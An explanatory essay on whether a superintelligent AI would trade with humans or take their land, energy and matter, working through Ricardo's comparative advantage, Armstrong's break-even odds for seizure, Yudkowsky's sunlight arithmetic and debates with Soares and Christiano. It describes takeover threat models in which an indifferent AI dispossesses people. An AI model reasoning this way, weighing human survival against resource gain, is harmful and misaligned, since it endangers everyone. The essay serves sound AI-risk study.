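# Whether gains from trade let a stronger agent expand its options without curtailing weaker ones

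## The question and the terms it needs

Gains from trade are the extra that two parties have after an exchange, compared with what each would have had on its own. Economists use them to explain why a productive country buys goods from a poorer one that is worse at making everything. Since about 2007, a few writers have applied the same reasoning to artificial intelligence. They argue that if an AI far more capable than any person still gains by trading with people, it has a reason to leave them their property and pay them for their work, and its reach could grow while they also grew richer.

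The dispute over that argument is easiest to see with two parties, one much stronger than the other. The stronger party wants to be able to do more, and the weaker party has things that would help, such as labour, metal ores, farmland and a share of the sunlight. The stronger party can trade for these things or take them. Taking includes force, fraud and displacement, as when a new arrival diverts a river and the village downstream goes dry. Sceptics reply that trade stops being worthwhile for the stronger party once the land, energy and matter that keep people alive are worth more to it than anything people can sell.

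### Terms

An agent's options are the range of outcomes it can still bring about. Writers on AI risk often call this power. Someone with a driving licence and three months' savings has the option of taking a job two towns away, which someone with neither lacks, even if both spend this week the same way. Having more options is different from being richer or more contented.

Almost any goal is easier to reach with more options. The thesis of instrumental convergence builds on this, holding that agents with very different goals will seek the same means, such as resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he gives the example of tax returns. Hardly anyone wants to fill one in, but people with all sorts of aims do, because failing to file brings trouble that would interfere with most of those aims. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro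 had made the same point about a chess-playing robot in a March 2008 talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He argued that the robot would try to get more space, time, energy and matter because these would help it play chess, and that it would have no built-in reason to mind whom it hurt in the process.

A modest goal does not obviously remove the motive to acquire resources. Bostrom considers an agent that wants only to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to check that there really were 32, and then to check the check, as long as doing so sacrificed nothing else it cared about. He also qualifies the thesis, noting that agents that cannot easily acquire resources, or that have rivals of similar strength, may not benefit from expanding.

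A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every task. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, observe that someone playing a strong chess program cannot predict its next move but can predict that it will win. They suggest that people may likewise be able to predict what a superintelligence would end up holding, but not how it would acquire it.

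The opportunity cost of using something is the value of its best alternative use. If a plumber turns down a call-out to spend the evening painting her own fence, the opportunity cost of her evening is what she would have earned from the call-out. This idea supports both sides of the dispute. The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, uses it to explain why a much stronger agent would value human output at all. An AI's computing time might be so valuable elsewhere that it would rather buy zinc from human miners than manage the mining itself. But leaving people their farmland also has an opportunity cost for the AI, which is whatever it could have made with the land.

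An outside option is what a party gets if there is no deal. A tenant with a second flat lined up can refuse a rent increase that a tenant with nowhere else to go would have to pay. For two countries at peace, the outside option is to make everything at home. An agent much stronger than its trading partner may have the option of taking the goods, in which case the weaker side's outside option is whatever remains.

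Last, an indifferent agent is one whose goals give no weight to what happens to people. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define the idea more precisely, calling an agent indifferent to a region of the world if its utility, the number by which it ranks outcomes, is the same whatever state the region is in. An indifferent agent can do harm without hostility, as when shoppers switch to a cheaper supermarket and the corner shop closes. Thompson also assumes an AI that puts zero weight on human welfare. This is the case where gains from trade matter, since an AI that cared about people would not need to profit from them to treat them well.

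### Three claims

The hopeful argument tends to run together three claims:

1. The stronger side gains something by trading with the weaker side, compared with ignoring it.
2. The stronger side gains more by trading than by taking.
3. The weaker side ends up with at least as many options as it had before.

An example from J. Storrs Hall, in *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his 2007 book *Beyond AI*, helps to distinguish them. A skilled worker can make eight widgets an hour, or four of the more complicated doohickeys. Her neighbour Joe can make one of either. In an eight-hour day she makes 64 widgets, he makes eight doohickeys, and she gives him twelve widgets for all eight. She finishes with 52 widgets and eight doohickeys, which would have taken her eight and a half hours alone, so the trade saves her half an hour. Joe finishes with twelve widgets, which would have taken him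 twelve hours alone, so it saves him four. Hall concluded that AIs would go on finding it worthwhile to trade with people however productive the AIs became.

Even if a stronger agent gains from trade, it might gain more by taking. Suppose, as Hall did not, that making widgets requires a workbench, and that the skilled worker owns a machine as fast as she is but has no bench for it. Taking Joe's bench would give her another eight hours of output a day, sixteen times what she saves by trading with him. She may still leave it alone because Joe might fight, the police might come, or the other neighbours might stop dealing with her, but these reasons are separate from the gains she makes by trading with Joe.

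A fair purchase does not settle what happens to Joe's options either. If she pays him well for the bench, he is richer that year, but afterwards he can make nothing and must buy everything. Or he might keep the bench and sell what he makes at a price that does not cover his food. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* notes that the theory shows two agents benefit from trade but not how they divide the benefit. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum to *AGI will not make labor worthless* argued that comparative advantage guarantees a person work, but not work that pays enough to eat.

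None of the three claims corresponds exactly to whether people survive. In some of Thompson's models, the AI gains more by taking than by trading, but it leaves people enough to go on producing so that it can take from them again the next year. They survive, but are poorer than trade would have made them. Whether a claim holds can also change over time. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants only to calculate digits of pi and cooperates with people while cooperation yields the most digits. If it came to expect more digits from destroying the human species, it would change its behaviour at once.

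### Who has argued what

Besides the example of Joe, Hall cited Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which programs that cooperated with other cooperators prospered over repeated games. He added that an AI with no natural lifespan would have unlimited time in which to be caught. He also argued that stealing benefits the thief only in the very short term, partly on the basis of World Bank estimates that natural resources make up 26 per cent of wealth in poor countries and only 2 per cent in rich ones, where most wealth lies in skills and institutions. Those estimates describe economies in which people do the producing, so they are weak evidence about an agent that could do the producing itself.

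Hall recognised that gaps in ability among AIs might be much wider than gaps among humans, and that this could remove the pressure to return favours. He thought a sudden leap by one AI unlikely and expected about a decade to pass between the first general AIs and ones significantly more capable than people. Peter (2007), a blogger who reviewed the book that September in *Beyond AI*, thought Hall had dropped this problem too quickly. He wrote that if AIs improved at unequal rates for long enough, most of the book's discussion of ethics would become irrelevant. He asked whether the Neanderthals would have fared differently had they learned to trade with humans, and did not think the answer obvious.

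Mark Waser reached a similar conclusion in 2008. He called ethics an attractor in the space of intelligent behaviour, meaning a state towards which intelligent agents tend wherever they begin. Citing humanity as his evidence, he argued that any agent with enough foresight would see that disregard for others works only briefly before "the villagers start gathering pitchforks and torches". His argument relied on the danger of making enemies, whereas Hall's relied heavily on the profit in exchange, so the two fail under different conditions. Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman answered Waser in 2010 by asking what happens if the AI is too powerful for people to threaten. Waser (2014), in *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self*, maintained that many diverse agents do better than a single immense one, so sociability wins eventually. He conceded that a badly designed AI could behave like a sociopath for long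 enough to be a problem.

In forum threads from about 2010, commenters objected to the argument from exchange. They said that an AI able to turn people into something more productive would compare trade with doing that, not with leaving them alone. In *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* (2013), Stuart Armstrong granted that an AI would rather trade with people than not, but added that it would much rather dispossess them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares modeled the conflict mathematically in 2016. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, disputed a popular analogy, arguing that people fail to trade with ants mainly because they cannot communicate with them. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2024, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that nothing people could sell would buy them even their small share of sunlight.

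Since 2024, economists and bloggers have had a separate dispute about wages, in which they mostly assume that nobody seizes anything. Noah Smith's 2024 essay *Plentiful, High Paying Jobs in the Age of AI* predicts good jobs for most people even if AI becomes better than humans at every task. The economist Pascual Restrepo concludes that wages would settle at the opportunity cost of the computing power needed to reproduce the work, and that labour's share of national income would fall towards zero. The forum essay *On comparative advantage and AGI* discusses how people who own no capital would live if AI outcompeted their labour.

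In a 2025 paper, revised in June 2026, Thompson brought the two discussions closer by asking when an indifferent AI would choose to trade, tax or steal. In a 2026 law article, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein proposed giving AI systems rights to own property and make contracts, so that both sides could rely on trade.

### The kinds of evidence

All three claims need testing, and no single kind of evidence can test them all. The law of comparative advantage is a theorem showing that both parties can gain from exchange if each keeps what it started with, but it doesn't show that each will keep it. Calculations about land and energy can show how much a stronger party gives up by leaving people where they are, but not how hard it would be to remove them. A mathematical model of an agent indifferent to an inhabited region shows what follows from that indifference when the region is easy to take,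 but it can't show whether anyone will build such an agent.

Models in which the stronger side can trade, tax or steal can show which conditions restrain it, such as patience or the presence of rivals, but their results depend on payoffs that the modeller chose. Models of risky fighting and enforceable agreements can show when both sides do better by settling than by fighting, but the settlement may still be poor for the side that would have lost the war. Growth models can trace wages and land prices, but they assume that property rights hold and so cannot show whether those rights would hold.

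Formal measures of options can detect when a voluntary deal leaves someone with fewer options, though they don't show how common such deals would be. Experiments record whether people and AI models trade or take when they can do either, but with stakes and differences in strength far smaller than the ones at issue. Conquest, forced labour and the fate of working horses after engines arrived are historical cases with real stakes. The stronger parties in those cases were humans, who fell ill, needed workers and sometimes felt shame, and an indifferent superintelligence might have none of those limits.

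## What the law of comparative advantage proves

The claim that a stronger party does better by trading with a weaker one than by ignoring it rests on a result that the English economist David Ricardo published in 1817 in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. He supposed that England needed the labour of 100 men for a year to make its cloth and 120 to make its wine, while Portugal needed 90 for the same cloth and 80 for the same wine. Portugal was better at both. If Portugal makes wine for both countries, England makes cloth for both, and they trade, England uses 200 men instead of 220, Portugal uses 160 instead of 170, and each has as much cloth and wine as before.

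Portugal has an absolute advantage in both goods because it can make each with fewer resources. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than another producer would. Portugal gives up eight-ninths of a unit of cloth (80 divided by 90) to make a unit of wine, while England gives up 1.2 units. So Portugal has the comparative advantage in wine and England has it in cloth.

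Econlib defends human work alongside AI with the example of a weaving apprentice in nineteenth-century Lancashire. The master could wind bobbins faster, but every hour of winding was an hour away from the loom, so the apprentice wound them. Similarly, an AI that uses its computing power to discuss a scan with one patient can't use it to read thousands of other scans, so a radiologist may keep the job of talking to patients even if the AI would be better at it.

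### Hot dogs and buns

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky illustrates the theorem with two invented countries before arguing that it would not protect people. In Freedonia, ten hot dogs take six hours to make and fifteen buns take four. In Sylvania, each batch takes ten hours. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours (18 on hot dogs and eight on buns) and Sylvania works 50 (30 and 20).

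Now Freedonia bakes an extra 30 buns and swaps them for 15 Sylvanian hot dogs. Freedonia spends 25 hours making 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, and Sylvania spends 45 hours making 45 hot dogs. Both countries eat what they ate before, but Freedonia works one hour less and Sylvania works five hours less.

To see why this works, divide the time a country needs for a hot dog by the time it needs for a bun. The answer is the opportunity cost of a hot dog, counted in buns. A Freedonian takes 36 minutes to make a hot dog and 16 to make a bun, so a hot dog costs 2.25 buns. A Sylvanian takes 60 minutes and 40 minutes, so a hot dog costs 1.5 buns. Freedonia gains by buying hot dogs at any price below 2.25 buns, since that is what it gives up by making them. Sylvania gains by selling them at any price above 1.5. Yudkowsky's swap sets the price at two, but any price between the limits would help both sides.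 This table keeps both countries' meals the same and changes only the price:

| Price of a hot dog | Hot dogs Sylvania sells for 30 buns | Time Freedonia saves | Time Sylvania saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 buns | 20 | 4 hours | none |
| 1.8 buns | 16⅔ | 2 hours | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 2 buns | 15 | 1 hour | 5 hours |
| 2.25 buns | 13⅓ | none | 6 hours 40 minutes |

The limits depend only on the ratio of the two times. If Freedonia became a thousand times faster at making both foods, it would still give up 2.25 buns to make a hot dog, and Sylvania would still save five hours at a price of two buns. Freedonia's own saving would shrink from an hour to 3.6 seconds. So an AI enormously more productive than people could still gain by trading with them.

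The theorem leaves the price open within those limits. In a comment on the forum post *Comparative advantage and when to blow up your island*, one reader described two people who could each earn $100 a day alone and $300 a day together. One offers the other $120 to join in and won't say what the work brings in. If the other accepts, they earn $20 more than they would alone, and the person making the offer earns $80 more. The reader thought economics courses often teach that both sides can gain from a trade, but much less often that it can be worth risking the deal to get a better share.

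### How the gains divide when one side is much larger

When many people buy and sell, competition sets the price, which depends partly on the relative size of the two economies. Suppose Freedonia's population grows a million-fold, so that it wants 30 million hot dogs and 30 million buns. Sylvania can make at most 50 hot dogs in its 50 hours. Freedonians therefore still make nearly all of their own hot dogs, and among themselves a hot dog costs 2.25 buns. If Sylvanians offered theirs for two buns, Freedonian buyers would bid against each other until the price reached 2.25. Sylvania then saves six hours and 40 minutes, the most it can, and Freedonia saves nothing.

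In standard trade theory, a large country may gain nothing from trading with a much smaller one. The encyclopedia article *The Ricardian Model* (Deardorff 2007) describes what happens when one country is too small to meet demand for the good it specialises in. Prices equal those the larger country had before trade, and the larger country "neither gains nor loses". A textbook chapter published by Macmillan gives the broader principle that a country gains more from trade the more its terms of trade (the rate at which its exports exchange for imports) improve. A tiny partner can't improve the terms of trade of a much larger country.

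Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, considers the objection that Ricardo's principle should lead AI to specialise in some kinds of work and leave the rest to people. He answers in a footnote that the principle requires only one of the two countries in Ricardo's model to specialise. If the "AGI country", where computers can do all the work that people do, is large enough, it makes both goods and sets their relative price. His reason is that computing power keeps growing while the supply of human labour does not. If only people did some kind of work that growth depends on, that work would become scarce relative to everything else, and it would be worth using AI for it too.

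Actual large economies are much less lopsided. Americans spend about eight cents of every dollar on imports, according to Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare's *The US Gains From Trade*. How much Americans would lose without those imports also depends on how easily they could replace them.

Growth in the larger country helps the smaller one for a while. Deardorff explains that if each country makes only its own speciality, a bigger workforce in one moves the price in favour of the other. But once the price reaches 2.25 buns, further growth in Freedonia saves Sylvania no more time.

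Improvements in Freedonia's methods can harm Sylvania. Ricardo concluded that if England found a better way to make wine, it would stop trading cloth for wine. If Freedonia cut the time for ten hot dogs from six hours to four, it would give up 1.5 buns for each hot dog, just as Sylvania does, and no price would benefit both sides. If it cut the time to two hours, it would give up only three-quarters of a bun, and trade could resume in the opposite direction, with Sylvania selling buns. Ricardo also considered this case, with England making all the wine and Portugal all the cloth. So people would probably always have a comparative advantage in something, but what that was and how much they could earn from it would depend on the AI's opportunity costs.

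Deardorff's result assumes that buyers compete. A single AI buying for itself would face no rival bids and might push the price down towards 1.5 buns. Freedonia would then save four hours out of 26 million. Even if it got all 50 hours of Sylvania's labour for nothing, it would gain 50 hot dogs, which its own people could make in 30 hours. The price therefore hardly matters to Freedonia, though it matters a great deal to Sylvania.

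Likewise, a vast AI would gain something by trading with humans, but too little to make it protect them if doing so took many resources. The exception would be a partner selling something the AI couldn't make with a reasonable amount of resources, and a superintelligence would rarely meet such a partner.

### What the theorem takes for granted

The table measures savings against working alone, so the theorem assumes that each side can refuse to trade and go back to working alone. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a forum post from 2024, describes a "Mirror Universe" version of Ricardo's story in which the dictator of England conquers Portugal. The Portuguese can no longer choose self-sufficiency, and the alternative to working for him is death. He would still put them to work on whatever they were comparatively good at, because that yields the most wine and cloth, but whether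 they gained would depend on what he wanted for them.

*Comparative Advantage is Not About Trade* describes comparative advantage as a principle of optimisation, which a person can use to allocate resources that are all their own. Specialisation alone is therefore no evidence that both sides are better off. Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, built a tool that shows which tasks people should do to maximise total output when AI is better at all of them. According to *On comparative advantage and AGI*, he acknowledged that this would not be enough to ensure that people flourish.

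Even where everyone is free to refuse, the theorem compares trade with isolation, not with how people live now. Suppose Sylvania has been selling hot dogs to Freedonia at two buns each when a newcomer arrives who can make them at a cost of one bun. The price falls to 1.4 buns. Sylvania now does best by baking buns and trading them for hot dogs, which gets it its usual meals in 48 hours, two fewer than in isolation but three more than before the newcomer arrived. People already trade with one another, so an AI that sold what some of them sell would be like the newcomer, and its arrival could leave those people worse off without anyone forcing them to do anything.

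The theorem also assumes that the workers survive. Deardorff's version gives each country a fixed supply of labour, and Yudkowsky objects that the arithmetic works only if everyone's labour "goes on existing". Suppose that Sylvanians need 30 hot dogs and 30 buns to stay alive but can work only 44 hours. Producing everything themselves would take 50 hours. If they can trade each hot dog for two buns, they need 45 hours, so trade saves them five hours but they still starve. At 2.25 buns per hot dog, they need 43 hours and 20 minutes and survive. The theorem allows either price. It also allows wages too low to live on, and what happened to working horses after engines arrived.

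The law also assumes that neither side can take what the other has. In the simplest version of the model, labour is the only input, so Sylvania has no land, ore or sunlight for Freedonia to take. Stuart Armstrong, in *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, explains why people seldom worry about such seizure in trade between nations. Hardly any nation is better than another at everything, and most of a country's value is in its people and infrastructure, which an invader would need time and effort to win over and rebuild. He concludes that comparative advantage will lead an AI to trade with people who already have guarantees that protect them, but that it adds no security for people who have none.

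Finally, the stronger side must be unable to create a better trading partner for itself. Ricardo wrote that English capitalists, and consumers in both countries, would be better off if the English moved the capital and labour they used for cloth to Portugal and both wine and cloth were made there. He relied on property owners being reluctant to send their wealth to a foreign country with unfamiliar laws. An AI deciding where to put its next machine might have no such reluctance. In *Organizing Intelligence*, a 2026 model of firms that employ both people and AI, skilled people can charge extra for being scarce because human abilities are fixed, but AI abilities can be copied for the cost of the computing power, which eliminates that extra charge.

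Copying still costs something, though, so in Restrepo's model cheap copies limit the price of human work but don't reduce it to zero. The more serious objection, which commenters raised in 2010, is that an AI might turn people into something more productive.

### Whether dealing with people would be cheap

Arranging a trade also takes time and resources. Deardorff notes that with transport costs, countries stop trading goods whose relative costs differ too little to cover the shipping. In the example, the limits of 1.5 and 2.25 buns differ by three-quarters of a bun, which takes a Freedonian 12 minutes to make and a Sylvanian half an hour. If arranging the sale of a hot dog takes a Freedonian more than 12 minutes, the trade won't happen. If Freedonia were a thousand times faster at making both foods, that limit would be under three-quarters of a second. Sylvanians could keep the trade going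 by doing most of the arranging themselves, since their limit would still be half an hour. A faster Freedonia might also write its messages faster, but it couldn't speed up the Sylvanians' replies, and the time spent waiting for them might be worth more than the hot dogs.

Handing work back and forth can cancel a comparative advantage too. Suppose a machine fetches, tapes and labels parcels, but a person is quicker at the taping. Carrying each parcel to the person and back might take more time than the person saves. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) proves a similar result for jobs made up of a series of steps. However large the human advantage at one step, the neighbouring steps can have costs that make it cheapest to give that step to AI as well.

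Katja Grace's essay about ants is partly about these costs. People who expect an AI to ignore or destroy humanity often say that humans don't trade with ants. Grace agrees that we don't, but she rejects the explanation that ants have nothing to offer. They could clean inside pipes, mend things in places too small for hands, chase other insects off crops, or leave a house when asked, and much of this work would be worth paying for. Humans could get hardly any of it by force, since killing the ants would yield only their dirt and a few crumbs.

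She roughly estimates the cost of having ants clean the floor of a small cafeteria. An ant eats about two milligrams a day, so a colony of a million needs two kilograms of food a day, which would cost about $3 as sugar. She raises this to $5 because foragers usually collect more than they eat themselves. To estimate how much a colony could clear, she uses meat ants, which take weeks to strip a carcass. Three weeks for a 1.5-kilogram animal comes to about 70 grams a day. The crumbs on the cafeteria floor probably weigh less than a 50-gram bread roll. So a colony could clean the floor for about $5 a day, while human cleaners in the United States cost around $35 an hour.

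$5 buys more than eight minutes of a cleaner's time, and a small floor may not need much longer, so the comparison is closer than it looks. Grace says floors are among the jobs where ants have the least advantage over people. Her case is stronger for pipes and the outsides of skyscrapers, which are hard for people to reach.

If ants' work is worth paying for, something else must prevent us from trading with them, and Grace argues that it is the lack of communication. Nobody can tell ants what the job is or that they will be paid, and ants may lack the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. An AI could talk to people, so this obstacle would not arise. The AI and the people would not need to share all their concepts either, since even "go over there and we won't kill you" would be a trade. But the weaker side would be accepting that trade under threat of death, so it would not get the gain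 over isolation that Ricardo's theorem guarantees.

One reader objected that people can communicate with dogs and some other animals, yet mostly own them rather than trade with them. Another replied that he would gladly give his dog treats in exchange for not eating deer droppings, but couldn't because he had no way to explain the offer. A third worried that if even one person in a hundred took an AI's terms as an insult and turned to sabotage, guarding against that person could cost more than the other 99 produced. Employers face a milder version of this problem and manage it with references and locks, but they usually can't do without employees.

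The most damaging reply was that even if talking were easy and bargains held, people would trade with ant colonies only if they couldn't build something that did the same work with fewer resources, including ants bred to eat less and ask for less. A robot vacuum cleaner that cost $400 and lasted three years would sweep the cafeteria for under 40 cents a day, plus electricity, so it would replace even ants that could talk. By the same argument, any work a person does could be done by some machine with fewer resources. Grace accepts that, while ants can do things people can't, people may at some point have nothing comparable to offer an AI. She adds that this might happen well after AI becomes very powerful, leaving people with niche uses until then.

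In a later thread about mosquitoes, a commenter argued that giving them stored animal blood in exchange for not biting anyone would be cheaper than wiping them out, if they could agree to it. Someone who expects technology to make extermination cheaper must explain why it wouldn't make the blood cheaper at the same rate. Another commenter answered that extermination is a one-time expense, while the space and energy it frees remain available permanently. Whether trade is the better choice therefore depends on how much that space and energy are worth.

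The prediction that machines would need fewer resources for every task is, by itself, a claim about absolute advantage, which the theorem already allows for. Freedonians make a hot dog in 36 minutes and Sylvanians take an hour, but Freedonians still gain by buying hot dogs from Sylvanians. As long as Sylvanians own their fields and feed themselves, Freedonia only needs to compare the price of a Sylvanian hot dog with the cost of making one at home. The prediction matters more if the AI can decide who uses the fields. The AI would then compare what people produce from the land and energy they live on with what its machines could produce from them, and if the prediction is right, the machines would produce more.

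## Comparing what people produce with the land and energy they use

Four quantities determine whether a stronger agent would do better by using people's land and energy itself than by trading with them. Suppose an AI can either trade with a person or take the resources that keep her alive, and that it values everything in one unit, such as joules.

- V is the value to the AI of what she sells it, after subtracting what it pays her and what it costs to deal with her.
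- W is what the AI would give up for the sake of her survival alone. An indifferent agent has a W of zero, and an agent that wanted her dead would have a negative one.
- R is the value of what the AI could make from the resources her life uses up.
- C is the cost of taking those resources, including the effort, the damage and the risk of failing.

The AI does at least as well by sparing her and trading as by taking when

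V + W ≥ R − C

A landlord who could turn a tenant's flat into an office makes the same calculation. V is her rent minus the cost of repairs, R is the rent from an office, C is the cost of evicting her and converting the flat, and W is the income he would give up to keep her because he likes her.

The law of comparative advantage concerns only V. Under the previous section's assumptions, V is greater than zero, but the AI will spare her only if V covers the part of R that W and C do not. Time matters too, because V and R usually recur every year, while the AI incurs C once. If the tenant is worth £9,000 a year to the landlord, an office would bring in £12,000 a year, and eviction and conversion cost £15,000, he gains by evicting her if he expects to own the building for more than five years.

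The rule covers only two courses of action, although an AI could also take half of someone's land or tax her. It also doesn't determine how well she lives if the AI spares her. For example, a landlord can still gain from keeping a tenant after raising her rent to the most she can pay.

### Hamburgers and cat videos

Stuart Armstrong's example in *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives numbers for V and R. A person uses 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI can make a hamburger for 5 joules and a video for 20. If she makes a video and trades it to the AI for two hamburgers, she gets them for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000. The AI gets the video for the 10 joules it uses to make the hamburgers, instead of 20, so V is 10 joules.

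R is 10,000 joules, the energy she used on the video, with which the AI could have made 500 videos. Bargaining wouldn't bring the AI's gain from trade close to R. She gives up one hamburger to make a video, so she won't accept less than one in exchange, and trading at that rate saves the AI 15 joules. However much the AI values videos, getting one for nothing would save it only 20 joules, because it can make its own with that much energy.

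A more capable AI has less reason to spare her. If it became ten times as efficient at making both goods, buying a video from her for two hamburgers would save it one joule, while taking her energy would still gain it 10,000.

With W at zero, only the losses involved in taking could deter the AI. Armstrong calculates that if a failed attempt only loses it the trade, the AI does better by trying whenever its chance of success is above 1 in 1,000. Trying yields 10,000 joules multiplied by that chance, while trading yields 10 for certain. The number of videos doesn't change this threshold, since a hundred a day would multiply both amounts by a hundred.

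Armstrong's own figure, "one chance in fifty thousand", is for someone who makes a hundred videos a day in a universe that lasts one day, and he doesn't derive it. It may come from the 50,000 videos the AI could make with that day's energy, since a 1 in 50,000 chance of getting them is worth one video on average. But buying the hundred videos would save the AI 1,000 joules, enough to make 50 videos of its own, so it would do better to trade at those odds.

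He adds that the AI would accept even worse odds if history lasted longer. This is true if people would go back to trading after a failed attempt. Over 50 days, the AI would then risk one day's trade to gain 50 days' energy, so the break-even chance of success would be about 1 in 50,000. If a failed attempt ended trade permanently, the break-even chance would stay at 1 in 1,000 however long history lasted.

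Punishment makes a bigger difference. If an AI that fails loses the trade and a further F joules, it needs a chance of success of at least (V + F) / (R + F). When F is 10,000 joules, the AI needs slightly better than even odds, and when F is a million, it needs 99 per cent. Armstrong allows for this, saying that an AI would hold back if it expected to lose more by trying than it would gain. The formula does not estimate how likely people would be to win a conflict.

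### Better trading partners

Armstrong's AI makes the videos itself, so its time might be too valuable to spend on hamburgers or zinc mining. In that case, it might leave people their resources and buy what they make. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for dealing with advanced AI, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) reply that this assumes AIs would lack the will or the opportunity to eliminate people and trade with a better partner instead. Humans already eliminate species of low economic value when they clear forests to build homes.

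Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes the same argument in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He says a big reason people haven't taken cows apart is that nobody can yet turn the parts into something more useful than a cow, and that cow numbers might collapse once laboratories can grow meat. Similarly, he argues, an AI would stop trading with people once it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner, or into a drone that didn't ask for payment.

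This raises R, the value of the best use of the resources, because that use may be to support another trader. Suppose the AI built something that could make two videos from 10,000 joules and sold them at the same price. The AI would save 20 joules instead of 10, without having to make any videos. The extra 10 joules would not justify much effort, so the effort of removing the person and building her replacement could still protect her. But a replacement that made 400 videos from the same energy would save the AI 4,000 joules. People would therefore need to be nearly as valuable to the AI as the best trader that the same land and energy could support, with C and W making up any difference.

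People are at a disadvantage in that contest because staying alive takes resources. *Comparative advantage and AI*, a forum post from November 2025, describes people's need for calories, space and oxygen as a minimum wage. Someone who owns land can meet some of those needs directly, but someone who owns nothing must buy everything with what the AI pays her, which may be too little. Machines need energy and materials too, but the AI can design them to need less.

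### The price of leaving sunlight for Earth

Many people who expect an AI to leave humanity alone argue that the solar system is so large that an AI with access to its energy would hardly miss the share that reaches Earth. Yudkowsky wrote his essay about sunlight to rebut this argument. He imagines an AI building a Dyson shell, a set of collectors that surrounds the Sun and captures its light, and asks how much sunlight the AI would give up by leaving a hole for Earth.

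Earth's share of the Sun's light is the area of Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere around the Sun as large as Earth's orbit. This equals r²/4d², where r is Earth's radius (6.4 million metres) and d is its distance from the Sun (150 billion metres). The result is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion. The same share of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is $77. Yudkowsky points out that Arnault can afford to send you $77, but that doesn't mean he will.

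In the rule, R is the $77, and the AI's total wealth doesn't appear. If V, W and C are all zero, the AI does slightly better by taking the sunlight, however rich it is. Earning the $77 would also be hard. Yudkowsky compares it to selling Arnault an Oreo for $77. Arnault would have to value the cookie at more than $77 and be unable to buy one for less elsewhere. Similarly, the AI can make its own cat videos for 20 joules, which limits what it will pay for them.

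Wealth would matter if the AI could run out of uses for energy, because then R would fall to zero. Yudkowsky replies that a modest AI would not stop others from being ambitious. If a company's AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would treat that as a failure and build another. He also argues that an AI's goals are likely to have many parts, and that it would want the Sun's whole output if even one part always benefited a little from more energy.

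How much energy an AI gives up by sparing people depends heavily on how it does so. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would keep everyone alive. That is about a two-hundred-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches Earth. If crops store one per cent of sunlight as food, feeding everyone takes a hundred times as much. At the other extreme, the AI could leave a gap in its shell of solar collectors so that sunlight still reaches Earth. The gap would have to move with Earth, and if the collectors couldn't get out of the way, it would have to extend all the way around Earth's orbit.

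| What the AI gives up | Share of the Sun's output | Same share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| The energy that human bodies run on | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.035 cents |
| Enough sunlight to grow that much food | 2 × 10⁻¹³ | 3.5 cents |
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | $77 |
| A fixed gap around Earth's whole orbit | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | $7 million |

The two arrangements that use the least land and energy would keep people alive, but probably indoors, on a planet with no oceans or forests as we know them. People would have far fewer options than they have now.

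One reader thought the comparison with Arnault was unfair because people would be asking to keep something they already have. Suppose you founded a company that made $77 a year, and Arnault took it over against your wishes and expanded it until it made $170 billion a year. You then ask for $77 a year to avoid starving. The reader expected the real Arnault to agree. But he would do so out of sympathy or to protect his reputation, and an indifferent AI would not feel sympathy. The example shows that some people have a positive W, but not that trade or a large fortune protects anyone.

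### Whether a slight preference would be enough

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in a comment on Soares's post that even a very weak wish for people to survive could be enough for an AI to spare them, because doing so would take so few of its resources. He guessed that killing people would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth.

Christiano thinks an AI would lose mostly time by sparing people. If it expanded its industry as fast as possible, it would ruin the human habitat. For example, factories on Earth that gave off a hundredth as much heat as the planet absorbs from the Sun would warm it by about 0.7 degrees. He guessed that keeping the planet livable would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year. A delay would put some galaxies out of reach because the universe is expanding, but this happens over billions of years, so a month makes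 very little difference.

Soares had argued that an AI could also expand faster by burning the biosphere. He recalled, without checking the calculation, that burning a square metre of biosphere would release about ten times the energy that a square metre receives from sunlight in a day. If so, burning all of it would release about as much energy as Earth receives from the sun in ten days, which a complete Dyson shell would collect in less than a thousandth of a second. The energy would be more useful to an AI that had not yet built the shell, but Christiano still calls the gain a rounding error compared with the month's delay.

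A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Christiano points out that people would spend much more than that on goals such as preserving the environment or respecting gods they don't believe in. He thinks an advanced AI's preferences would probably be messy too, and might well include caring a little about the civilisation that built it.

If an AI devotes a fixed share of its resources to people, W grows with those resources, whereas the wealth of an indifferent AI is irrelevant. A trillionth of the Sun's output is 385 terawatts, nearly 500 times what human bodies run on but only about 1/450 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. A trillionth of what an AI could collect from many galaxies would be worth far more than all of Earth's sunlight. But the AI would have to be willing to spend that future wealth on people now. Otherwise, it might destroy the planet before becoming rich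 enough to spare it.

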